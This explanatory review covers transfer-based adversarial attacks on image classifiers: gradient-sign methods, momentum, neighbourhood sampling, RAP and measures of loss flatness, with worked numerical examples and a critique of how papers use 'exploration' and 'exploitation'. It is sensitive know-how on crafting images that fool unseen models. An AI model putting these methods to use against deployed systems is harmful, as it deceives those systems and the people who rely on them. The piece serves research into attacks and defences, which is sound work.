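# Exploration and exploitation in transferable adversarial attacks: how gradients are sampled, and whether the results carry over to vision-language models

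## How an adversarial image made on one model fools another

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misinterpret it. It looks like the same photograph to a person, perhaps with a little grain, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now assigns it to another class. An image altered to fool one model often fools others, even those with a different design and different training data. This is called transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a model can prepare the image on another model that is freely available. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred methods for raising the rate of transfer. Many recent methods compute gradients at sampled points around the image, and some researchers also test the results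 on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

### The attacker's task

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an image using the gradients of one model, called the surrogate. The altered image is meant to fool another model, the target, whose gradients the attacker never sees. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017, distinguishes "white box" attackers, who know every weight of a model, from "black box" attackers, who do not. Some black-box attackers can send the model trial inputs and watch the outputs, but a pure transfer attack is made without any such trials.

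The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Most of these studies allow a change of 16, or 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept their main experiments at or below 16 because people see such changes as small noise, if they notice them at all. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 image by up to 16 each.

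An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Its attack success rate on a model f is the share of M altered images that the model misclassifies:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula also counts images that the model would have misclassified without the attack, unless the researchers remove them first.

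A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives one chosen wrong class, and it is much harder to transfer than an untargeted attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that untargeted attacks transferred easily, whereas targeted images made with the methods then available almost never led another model to give the chosen label. The gap was still present in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), where a standard targeted attack run on one surrogate model succeeded on 98.1% of images for that model and at most 0.2% for each of eight others.

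What the attacker actually computes is an optimisation on the surrogate. A classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; if it falls to 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The attacker looks for the image that makes the surrogate's loss as high as possible within the budget:

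$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. This objective does not include the target model, so any transfer is a by-product.

### From one signed step to the look-ahead

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, lists for every pixel value how fast the loss would change if that value rose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

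$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this step would be the exact solution under the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the step to work, and that it has a large effect because the input has many dimensions. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn. With 268,203 inputs, an average weight size of 0.00001 and a budget ε of 16, the output shifts by about 43, though each input contributes very little. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel.

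Over a distance of 16 levels the loss of a real network bends, and a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway along. The iterative method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right\}$$

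Clip moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Allowed values are within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. With T steps, researchers commonly set the step size α to ε/T, so ten steps of 1.6 levels add up to an ε of 16. Each update of the image is called an outer step.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g and steps along its sign:

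$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over the whole image. Dividing by it stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated total carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked near 1, which is still the usual setting.

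The variant of Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, called NI-FGSM, borrows an idea that the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Since the accumulated total will push the image onward in any case, the attacker first jumps ahead along it and computes the gradient there:

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

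The attack then computes the new gradient at $x_t^{nes}$ instead of $x_t$ and adds it to the total as before. The step still starts from $x_t$, so the jump only determines where the gradient is computed. If the loss starts to fall a little way ahead, the look-ahead gradient can correct the direction before the image reaches that point.

### One pixel through two steps

Suppose one colour value of one pixel starts at 120, with ε = 16, α = 1.6 and μ = 1, so it may end anywhere from 104 to 136. To make the arithmetic easier, we divide each gradient by the average of its absolute values instead of their sum. This leaves the steps of MI-FGSM unchanged and makes the look-ahead jump large enough to see. With the sum, which the printed formula uses, a typical jump would be a few millionths of a level.

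The scaled gradient for this value is initially +2.0, so every iterative method raises the value to 121.6. At the new image, the gradient is −0.5. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the latest gradient, so it lowers the value. MI-FGSM adds −0.5 to the stored 2.0, gets +1.5, and raises the value again. NI-FGSM computes its gradient at a look-ahead image, where this value is 121.6 + 1.6 × 2.0 = 124.8 and all the other pixels are shifted in the same way. If the gradient there is −2.5, adding it to the stored 2.0 gives −0.5, so NI-FGSM lowers the value.

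| Method | Value after step 1 | Gradient used in step 2 | Sign followed in step 2 | Value after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 121.6 | −0.5 | minus | 120.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 121.6 | −0.5, added to +2.0 | plus | 123.2 |
| NI-FGSM | 121.6 | −2.5, added to +2.0 | minus | 120.0 |

FGSM would have set the value to 136 in one step. A targeted attack aims to make a chosen class likely, so the attacker puts that class in the loss in place of the true class and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it.

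### The usual test bed

Most of the numbers in this literature come from one set of 1,000 photographs, called ImageNet-compatible because they fit the classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Kurakin and colleagues gathered them for the 2017 contest because they wanted pictures that no public dataset contained. They labelled the pictures with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. The contest used budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Later work mostly uses the largest, with ten outer steps of 1.6/255.

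The target models fall into a few families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, process an image through small local filters. Vision transformers, such as ViT, cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Adversarially trained models are trained on altered images with correct labels, which makes them harder to fool. Niu and colleagues test four convolutional networks, two transformers and three adversarially trained models. Wang and colleagues use four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate, and run targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. The older papers differ a little. Dong and colleagues, for example, drew 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and kept only those that all their models classified correctly, so that no image was misclassified before the attack.

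### Strong on the surrogate, weak on the target

On the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, images that I-FGSM makes on a surrogate model, ResNet-50, fool that model 99.6% of the time but fool a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. Images made with the cruder FGSM fool ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but they fool the transformer 11.9% of the time. So I-FGSM does better at the stated problem of raising the surrogate's loss within the budget, but worse at the attacker's goal of fooling another model.

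Dong and colleagues had seen the same pattern among convolutional networks. Moving from FGSM to ten steps of I-FGSM raised the success rate on the surrogate, Inception-v3, from 72.3% to 100%, but lowered it on the related Inception-v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. I-FGSM's transfer declined gradually as they increased the number of steps from one to ten. With momentum added, the attack (MI-FGSM) also reached 100% on the surrogate, but fooled Inception-v4 with 48.8% of its images. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM with the same number of steps.

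Their explanation starts from the idea that different models draw similar, but not identical, boundaries between classes. Around any photograph a model may have small regions of high loss that other models lack. I-FGSM goes wherever the latest gradient points and easily ends in one of these, whereas accumulated gradients keep a steadier course and can carry the image past. Dong and colleagues did measure steadier directions under momentum. (Later researchers ask whether it also matters how flat the loss is around the place where the image ends up.)

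They also mention that MI-FGSM's changes may transfer better simply because they are larger. A steady direction moves pixels further from their starting values, as in the worked example, where I-FGSM returned to 120 and MI-FGSM reached 123.2. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore make changes of quite different total size. But size can't be the full explanation, because FGSM changes practically every value by the maximum the budget allows and still transfers less well than MI-FGSM.

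### The analogy with overfitting

Most papers in the field compare the puzzle to overfitting, in which a machine learning model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Dong and colleagues proposed the comparison, and Lin and colleagues spelled it out. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the test data, and the attacker fits the pixels of the adversarial image as training fits a model's parameters. In these terms, I-FGSM overfits the surrogate, and FGSM, which takes a single step, underfits it.

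If making an adversarial image is like training a network, with surrogate models as the training data, then using more surrogates should improve transfer, and it does. Using MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 with at most 69.8% of the images they made on any one of three other models, but with 87.9% of those they made on all three together. As an easier alternative to adding models, Lin and colleagues averaged gradients over copies of the image at reduced pixel intensity, much as people enlarge a training dataset with modified pictures. The analogy explains momentum less well. Lin and colleagues credit Nesterov's method with faster and better convergence in training, but I-FGSM already converges almost perfectly on the surrogate, so the analogy alone gives no strong reason to expect a better optimiser to improve transfer.

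Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the comparison into mathematics. They treat models as draws from a distribution over weights θ and define two averages of the loss ℓ for an altered image x′:

$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\right], \qquad L_E(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x'), y)$$

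$L_P$ is the average loss over all possible target models, and $L_E$ is the average loss over the attacker's N surrogates. The attacker can directly raise only $L_E$ and hopes that doing so also raises $L_P$. Yao and colleagues prove that the image that maximizes $L_E$ falls short of the best possible $L_P$ within the budget by at most twice the largest gap between the two averages. Learning theory has a result of the same form for training error and test error.

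The analogy between surrogates and training examples is loose in several places. Standard theory assumes that training examples are independent draws. Yao and colleagues point out that surrogates are not independent, because people train them on similar data for similar tasks, so they needed newer mathematical tools to do without the assumption. A bigger difficulty is that most attacks in this literature use a single surrogate, which corresponds to fitting hundreds of thousands of parameters to one example. The guarantee that Yao and colleagues derive tightens as the number of surrogates grows, but with one surrogate, one of its terms alone is more than six times the highest value the loss can take, so the guarantee excludes no possible loss.

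Their main theorem also assumes that the surrogate and target come from the same space of weights, although they discuss an extension to different spaces. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer do not share a space. In the analogy, moving from one to the other amounts to testing on a different kind of data, so failure there need not mean ordinary overfitting. The I-FGSM results of Wang and colleagues suggest that both overfitting and the difference between architectures limit transfer. Images made on ResNet-50 fool that model 99.6% of the time, but they fool VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and the transformer only 7.5% of the time.

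## What exploitation and exploration mean in a transfer attack

Many recent papers describe balancing exploitation and exploration as the remedy for overfitting to a surrogate. The terms come from the study of repeated decisions, where their exact meaning depends on feedback from the system that determines the outcome, and a transfer attacker gets no such feedback.

### The trade-off in bandit problems

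The standard setting for studying exploration and exploitation is the multi-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which an algorithm has K possible actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, it chooses one arm and collects a reward drawn from that arm's fixed probability distribution. The algorithm does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. In one of Slivkins's examples, a news website picks a headline for each new visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

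The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. If $\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm a, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages and $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round t, then

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

In a multi-armed bandit problem, exploitation means choosing the arm with the best estimated reward so far, and exploration means choosing another arm to improve the estimate of its reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, date the study of these problems to the 1930s.

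Suppose the website knows that 5% of visitors click on its current headline. A new headline will attract either 2% or 7%, with equal probability, so its expected rate is slightly lower, at 4.5%. If 10,000 visitors are coming, the current headline will bring about 500 clicks. The website could instead explore by showing the new headline to the first 1,000 visitors, then exploit what it learned by showing the better headline to the rest. The trial loses about five clicks on average (45 instead of 50), but it almost certainly reveals the new headline's true rate, and the expected total rises to about 585. With only 1,000 visitors in all, the same trial would be a waste, because no visitors would be left to benefit from the result.

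Exploration and exploitation compete because, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, the learner's decisions determine which rewards it observes. A learner that always takes the arm that looks best may settle on a poor one after a few unlucky draws and never discover the mistake. Good algorithms keep the regret to the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

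### No feedback from the target

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) compares the bandit with prediction from expert advice, a closely related problem that differs only in that the decision maker afterwards sees the losses of all the options, including those it did not choose. A transfer attack fits neither problem. On the surrogate, the attacker can compute the loss and its gradient at any image, limited only by computing time. The attacker never queries the target, so it gets no feedback from it. An attacker who could send trial images to the target would face something like a bandit problem, because each answer would give information about the target.

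A transfer attack also has no running reward. Computing a gradient at a nearby point where the surrogate's loss is low does not make the final image worse. In this respect, a transfer attack is most like best arm identification, a bandit problem in which the player only has to name the best arm at the end. But that player samples the same arms that determine whether the answer is right, whereas the attacker samples the surrogate and succeeds or fails on the target.

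A typical attack takes ten outer steps. Before each one, it computes gradients at twenty points around the current image, for 200 gradients in total. It combines these gradients into a direction and moves the image a small step that way, whereas someone testing headlines would compare the options and keep the best one.

Exploration in a transfer attack therefore means looking for maxima of the surrogate's loss with certain surroundings, usually flat ones, on the assumption that they are more likely to be maxima for other models too. The attacker learns nothing about the target this way. Exploration also conflicts less with exploitation than it does in a bandit problem, where trying an arm that looks inferior uses up a round that could have gone to the arm that looks best. A region of the loss can be both high and flat, so an attacker need not give up one to get the other, although particular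 methods may do so in practice.

### Three hills

A one-dimensional example shows why the bet can be sensible. Reduce the image to a single number x, and suppose the attacker knows the surrogate's loss everywhere. The loss is zero except on three triangular hills, which stand far apart. A hill with its peak at c, height h and half-width w has the loss

$$L(x) = h \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|x - c|}{w}\right)$$

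The narrow hill has height 10 and half-width 0.1, the middle hill has height 8 and half-width 1, and the broad hill has height 6 and half-width 4. The target's loss curve has the same shape but is shifted left or right by up to 0.2, with every shift equally likely. The attacker has to choose x without knowing the shift.

The middle hill gives the highest expected loss on the target, although the narrow hill is higher and the broad hill is flatter. At the peak of the narrow hill, the surrogate's loss is 10. Half of the possible shifts are larger than 0.1 and leave the image on flat ground, where the target's loss is zero. For the other half, the target's loss averages 5, so the expected loss over all shifts is 2.5. On the middle hill, the average shift of 0.1 lowers the loss by a tenth of the hill's height, and the expected loss is 7.2. On the broad hill, the expected loss is 5.85.

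The result depends on how far apart the two models are:

| Hill | Loss on the surrogate | Expected target loss, shift up to 0.02 | Shift up to 0.2 | Shift up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 9.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 8 | 7.92 | 7.20 | 4.00 |
| Broad | 6 | 5.99 | 5.85 | 5.25 |

The narrow hill is best if the largest possible shift is below about 0.04, and the broad hill is best if it is above about 0.6. Even an attacker who knows the surrogate perfectly cannot tell which case applies, because the size of the shift depends on the target.

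The example also shows why an attacker might sample around the image. The expected target loss at x is exactly the surrogate's average loss over all points within 0.2 of x. Maximising that average therefore maximises the expected target loss, provided the models differ only by a shift and the sampling radius matches it. With a radius of 1, the attacker would choose the broad hill and get 5.85 instead of 7.2.

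An attack that finds a flat hill still has to climb it. Suppose it finds the middle hill but stops halfway up, 0.5 from the peak. Its expected loss on the target is then only 4, less than at the top of the broad hill. According to Niu and colleagues, random sampling has this fault. It reaches a flat region but moves slowly towards the centre, while a momentum attack climbs quickly to a sharp peak. Their method, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), shifts each sample along the sign of the previous sample's gradient and is meant to get closer to the centre.

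### A target without the hill

The example assumes that every hill on the surrogate also exists on the target. Suppose instead that the middle hill exists only because the surrogate relies on a background texture that the target ignores. The target's loss there is then zero whatever the shift, so the flatness of the surrogate's hill does not help.

A small chance of this is enough to change the choice. If a share q of possible targets lack the middle hill but all of them have the broad one, the expected loss on the middle hill falls to 7.2 × (1 − q), which is below the broad hill's 5.85 once q exceeds about 19%. The broad hill could just as well be the missing one, since a wide region of high loss may also be peculiar to one model. The attacker cannot learn q from the surrogate's curve, however many points they sample.

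A second surrogate would give some evidence, since a hill that appears on two models is less likely to be a peculiarity of one. This fits the gain that Dong and colleagues found when they made images on three models together. The very low success of I-FGSM from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer is harder to interpret, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether the transformer's hills are displaced or absent.

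Real images also have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and the loss around a peak may be flat in most directions and steep in a few. An attacker can judge such a neighbourhood by its average loss or by its lowest loss. The choice makes little difference in the one-dimensional example, where the average over the possible shifts at the peak of the middle hill is 7.2 and the lowest value is 6.4. The two can be much further apart in many dimensions, and this is where researchers disagree about what counts as exploration.

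### Opposite names for the same procedure

Niu and colleagues define exploitation as maximising "attack potency" and exploration as enhancing "cross-model generalization". In their account, momentum methods exploit too much, while methods that sample around the image explore too much. They isolate the sampling component in its simplest form, which takes N random points around the current image and adds up their gradients. Written as an average, which has the same direction, it is

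$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(x_t + p_i,\, y), \qquad p_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\zeta, \zeta)$$

Here $p_i$ is random noise drawn separately for each pixel value, and ζ is the sampling radius. According to Niu and colleagues, the averaged gradient points only roughly towards flat regions, because the independent samples give unstable directions. The image ends up in a flat region, but at a lower loss than it could have reached.

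The first version of *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an attack that shifts its random samples towards points where its objective is low. A later, rewritten version divides flatness-seeking attacks into average-case attacks, which raise the average loss around the image, and worst-case attacks, which concentrate on the least favourable points. Qiu and colleagues say that average-case attacks over-exploit, because they follow the direction most neighbours share and settle too early on a mediocre maximum, and that worst-case attacks over-explore, because they move from one extreme point to another. The procedure in the formula above is an average-case attack, so Qiu and colleagues say it over-exploits, while Niu and colleagues say it over-explores.

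The two groups disagree partly because they compare the procedure with different alternatives. One group compares it with a momentum attack, which computes one gradient at the current image, so sampling twenty random neighbours looks like a wide search. The other compares it with a search for the worst neighbour, so averaging over the neighbours looks conservative. Both groups think the procedure stops at too low a maximum, but they disagree about why.

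Another problem is that Niu and colleagues define exploration as enhancing generalisation to other models, which makes "exploration improves transfer" true by definition, so no experiment could contradict it. The claim is testable only if exploration refers to something measurable on the surrogate, such as flatness, as it does in their comparisons of loss surfaces.

### Gradient similarity as a measure

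To support their labels, Qiu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive updates in four attacks. They ran each attack for 100 steps on 100 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The worst-case attacks were RAP, which looks for a nearby point of low loss and raises the loss there, and PGN, which penalises large gradients around the image. The average-case attacks were FEM, which averages over uniformly random neighbours, and TPA. The table's last column comes from the paper's main comparison, which used 1,000 images and the same pair of models. Most attacks in that comparison took ten steps, but RAP took 400.

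| Attack | Group | Mean similarity between updates | Success on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Worst-case | 0.10 | 70.2% |
| PGN | Worst-case | 0.25 | 86.3% |
| FEM | Average-case | 0.38 | 89.4% |
| TPA | Average-case | 0.88 | 60.5% |

Qiu and colleagues interpret the low values as a sign of oscillation, and therefore of over-exploration, and the high values as over-exploitation. They add that success rates stopped improving in both groups. Success is highest at intermediate similarity, as we would expect if balance mattered. But the four attacks differ in many other ways, and Qiu and colleagues say that the most successful one, FEM, exploits too much. FEM's similarity value is also much closer to that of PGN, which is in the other group, than to that of TPA. The grouping is uncertain too, because the earlier version of their paper described PGN as sampling randomly without searching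 for bad points.

More fundamentally, similarity between updates measures how straight the path is, not how much ground it covers. An attack that climbs the broad hill from its foot travels a distance of 4 with a similarity of 1 throughout. An attack that jumps back and forth across the top of the middle hill visits nothing new, but it counts as exploring more because its similarity is −1.

Averaging gradients also raises the similarity between updates, whatever the shape of the loss. Suppose every sampled gradient has a common part of length 1 that stays the same from step to step, and a random part of length 3 at right angles to the common part and to all the other random parts. An attack that uses one such gradient per step has a similarity of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10 between updates. Averaging twenty of them per step on the same loss surface shrinks the random part and raises the similarity to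 1/(1 + 9/20) = 0.69.

Niu and colleagues also use cosine similarity as evidence, but they compare each sample's gradient with the average gradient of all the samples within a single outer step. They interpret low similarity as a sign of more exploration, and report low similarity for GGS. In a longer analysis, they found that the similarity for GGS rises over the inner samples and then levels off, and they conclude that the attack favours the later, steadier gradients. So they treat both the low similarity and its later rise as points in favour of the method.

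The two measurements can give opposite impressions of the same attack. In the constructed case above, each sampled gradient has a similarity of only 0.38 with the average of its own step, while the averages of successive steps have a similarity of 0.69, so the samples look varied but the updates look uniform. This may be why one group sees exploration in random sampling and the other sees exploitation.

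Neither measurement shows whether the image ended up in a flat region. Qiu and colleagues measured flatness as the average change in the surrogate's loss when they moved the finished images to random points within 32/255. On ResNet-50 the change was 15.98 for RAP, 12.20 for FEM, 2.93 for PGN and 2.71 for TPA. RAP had the lowest similarity between updates and the least flat surroundings, while TPA had the highest similarity and the flattest surroundings. If exploration means finding flat regions, ranking these two attacks by gradient similarity gives the wrong order.

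The terms are more useful when they describe what an attacker is looking for. Exploitation then means seeking a higher loss on the surrogate, and exploration means searching nearby points for regions where the loss is both high and flat. By these definitions, random averaging and worst-case search are both exploration, and so is MEF, the attack in which Qiu and colleagues combine them. Judging whether any of them explores too much or too little also requires measurements of loss height, flatness and transfer.

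## Flatness of the loss around an adversarial image

Researchers use "flatness" for several different quantities, and an image can be flat by one measure and steep by another. Some measures average over the image's neighbours while others take the worst neighbour, and they may compare losses or gradients. A separate line of research uses the word for how the loss changes with a model's weights rather than with the image.

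### Four measures

Let x′ be the adversarial image and z a neighbour that differs from it by at most r in every pixel value. Qiu and colleagues define average-case flatness as the expected change in loss at a random neighbour, and worst-case flatness as the largest change at any neighbour:

$$\bar{R}^{(0)}(x') = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,|L(z) - L(x')|\,\right], \qquad \hat{R}^{(0)}(x') = \max_{z}\,|L(z) - L(x')|$$

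A smaller value means flatter surroundings. These measures are of zeroth order because they use the loss itself. The first-order measures use its gradient:

$$\bar{R}^{(1)}(x') = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,\|\nabla L(z) - \nabla L(x')\|\,\right], \qquad \hat{R}^{(1)}(x') = \max_{z}\,\|\nabla L(z) - \nabla L(x')\|$$

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, use a slightly different first-order measure, the length of the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, without subtracting the gradient at the centre. Where the loss has a constant gradient, both first-order measures above are zero, but theirs equals the steepness of the slope. The definitions agree at a true peak, where the gradient is zero, but they can differ when an attack reaches the limit of its budget, because it may end on a slope.

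Three one-dimensional curves show how much the measures can disagree. In each, the loss is 10 at the adversarial image, d is the distance from that image, and r is 1. The first curve is a round hill, 10 − 2d². The second is a plateau at 10 with one V-shaped dip to 4 between d = 0.4 and d = 0.6. The third is a plateau with small ripples, 9.9 + 0.1 cos(20πd).

| Curve | Average change in loss | Largest change in loss | Average change in gradient | Largest change in gradient |
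|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round hill | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cracked plateau | 0.30 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| Rippled plateau | 0.10 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The cracked plateau is flatter than the round hill by the average change in loss, but less flat by the other three measures. The rippled plateau is the flattest by both measures of the loss, but less flat than the hill by both measures of the gradient.

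If the target's curve is the surrogate's curve shifted at random by up to 1, the expected target losses are 9.33, 9.70 and 9.90, and the average change in loss ranks them correctly. The largest change matters to an attacker who wants the image to work for every possible shift.

The gap between the average and the worst case is much larger in a real image, for the same reason that a signed step shifts a linear model far more than random noise does. If the loss is linear and its gradient has the same magnitude for all 268,203 pixel values, the worst neighbour changes the loss about 1,100 times as much as a typical random one, so twenty random samples provide almost no information about the worst case.

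Even two average-case measures of the loss can rank attacks in opposite orders. In the first version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues divided each change in loss by the distance to the neighbour. On ResNet-50 this gave 0.065 for RAP and 0.100 for PGN, so RAP's images were flatter. In the later version they measured the plain change in loss, and PGN's images were far flatter than RAP's. The two versions also used different radii, which may also have contributed to the reversal, because the loss can be flat close to an image and steep further out.

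### Flatness in a model's weights

In machine learning, flatness first described trained models. Training adjusts a model's weights on fixed data to lower the loss, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. A transfer attack instead keeps the surrogate model fixed and changes the image to maximize the loss.

Flatness around an image is easy to confuse with flatness around a model's parameters. Niu and colleagues describe flat maxima as regions where small changes in the model's parameters barely affect the loss, but their plots show the loss as the image moves. The two are connected to a limited extent, because many networks begin by multiplying the image by a matrix of weights, W. Replacing W with W + E has the same effect on the adversarial image x′ as moving it by some p for which Wp = Ex′, if such a p exists. If the loss is flat around the image,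 it therefore also varies little under changes to W for which p is small. Changes to later layers need not correspond to any small movement of the image, and switching to a model with a different architecture is not a small change of weights.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied whether flatness in the surrogate's weights helps transfer. They measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue measures worst-case curvature, and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, measures average-case curvature. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and cut the learning rate tenfold after 50 passes through the data and again after 100. Both measures dropped immediately after each cut, and adversarial images made on the model transferred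 best just afterwards. As training continued, the curvature slowly rose again and transfer declined.

They then trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights where the loss is flat. Each SAM step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. With ρ at 0.3, six times the original setting, images made on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fooled ten other models 48.8% of the time on average at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training. Better classification does not explain the gain, because the large ρ lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.9% on the smaller ResNet-18. Stronger weight decay, another common form of regularisation, did not improve transfer.

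An attacker can use such a surrogate and also search for an image around which the loss is flat. In the tests of Gubri and colleagues, RAP added seven or eight points on each surrogate, reaching 26.2% on the ordinary one and 56.2% on the one trained with SAM. They conclude that the two methods act on separate factors. SAM gives the surrogate a more general representation of images, and RAP keeps the adversarial image from fitting any one representation too closely.

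### Reverse Adversarial Perturbation

RAP applies the idea behind SAM to the image. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, look for an adversarial image whose worst neighbour still has a high loss. For an untargeted attack, the problem is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon_n} L(x' + n,\, y)$$

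The change n is the "reverse" perturbation, which undoes as much of the attack as possible. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood equals the loss at the image minus the largest drop, so the objective gives the loss at the image and worst-case flatness equal weight.

Each outer step of RAP has three parts:

1. Set n to zero.
2. Move n downhill T times, by $\alpha_n \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x'+n, y))$ each time, with $\alpha_n = \varepsilon_n / T$.
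3. Compute the gradient at x′ + n and move x′, not x′ + n, one signed step uphill along it.

Suppose the loss peaks at 10 and falls by 10 per unit on the left and by 2 per unit on the right. Within 0.3 of the peak, the lowest loss is 7, on the steep side. An image 0.2 to the right of the peak has a loss only 0.4 lower than the peak, and the lowest loss within 0.3 of it is 9. This image is the exact solution, but RAP's inner loop does not always find the worst neighbour, because it only follows the slope down from the current image. If it starts 0.05 to the right of the peak, it moves right and stops at a loss of 9.3, although the loss falls to 7.5 on the left.

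Qin and colleagues ran RAP for 400 outer steps of 2/255. A pixel can go from its original value to the edge of the budget in eight such steps, so most of the steps adjust the image within the budget. They also ran the baseline attacks for 400 steps. In most runs the neighbourhood was 16/255 and the inner steps were 2/255, so each outer step had eight inner steps.

RAP did slightly worse than ordinary attacks at first and overtook them later. Qin and colleagues suggest that looking for flat surroundings is wasteful while the image barely fools the surrogate. Their late-start version runs an ordinary attack for the first 100 steps and uses the inner loop only in the remaining 300. This raised average success on targeted attacks by a further 2.6 points. Starting the inner loop even later, up to step 200, brought little further gain.

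The late start also saves computation. With K outer steps, of which the first $K_{LS}$ skip the inner loop, the number of gradients is

$$K + (K - K_{LS}) \cdot T = 400 + 300 \times 8 = 2{,}800$$

Without the late start it would be 3,600. A ten-step momentum attack needs ten.

The size of the neighbourhood raises a problem with the objective itself. The adversarial image lies within 16/255 of the original photograph, so a neighbourhood of 16/255 around it always contains the photograph. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood therefore cannot exceed the photograph's own loss, which is close to zero if the surrogate classifies it confidently and correctly. For any radius r of at least ε,

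$$\hat{R}^{(0)}(x') \geq L(x', y) - L(x, y)$$

So the more an attack raises the loss, the less flat its image must be by this measure. RAP cannot reach a neighbourhood of uniformly high loss at this radius. Its inner loop instead provides a useful direction, the gradient at a neighbour that the surrogate recognises more easily.

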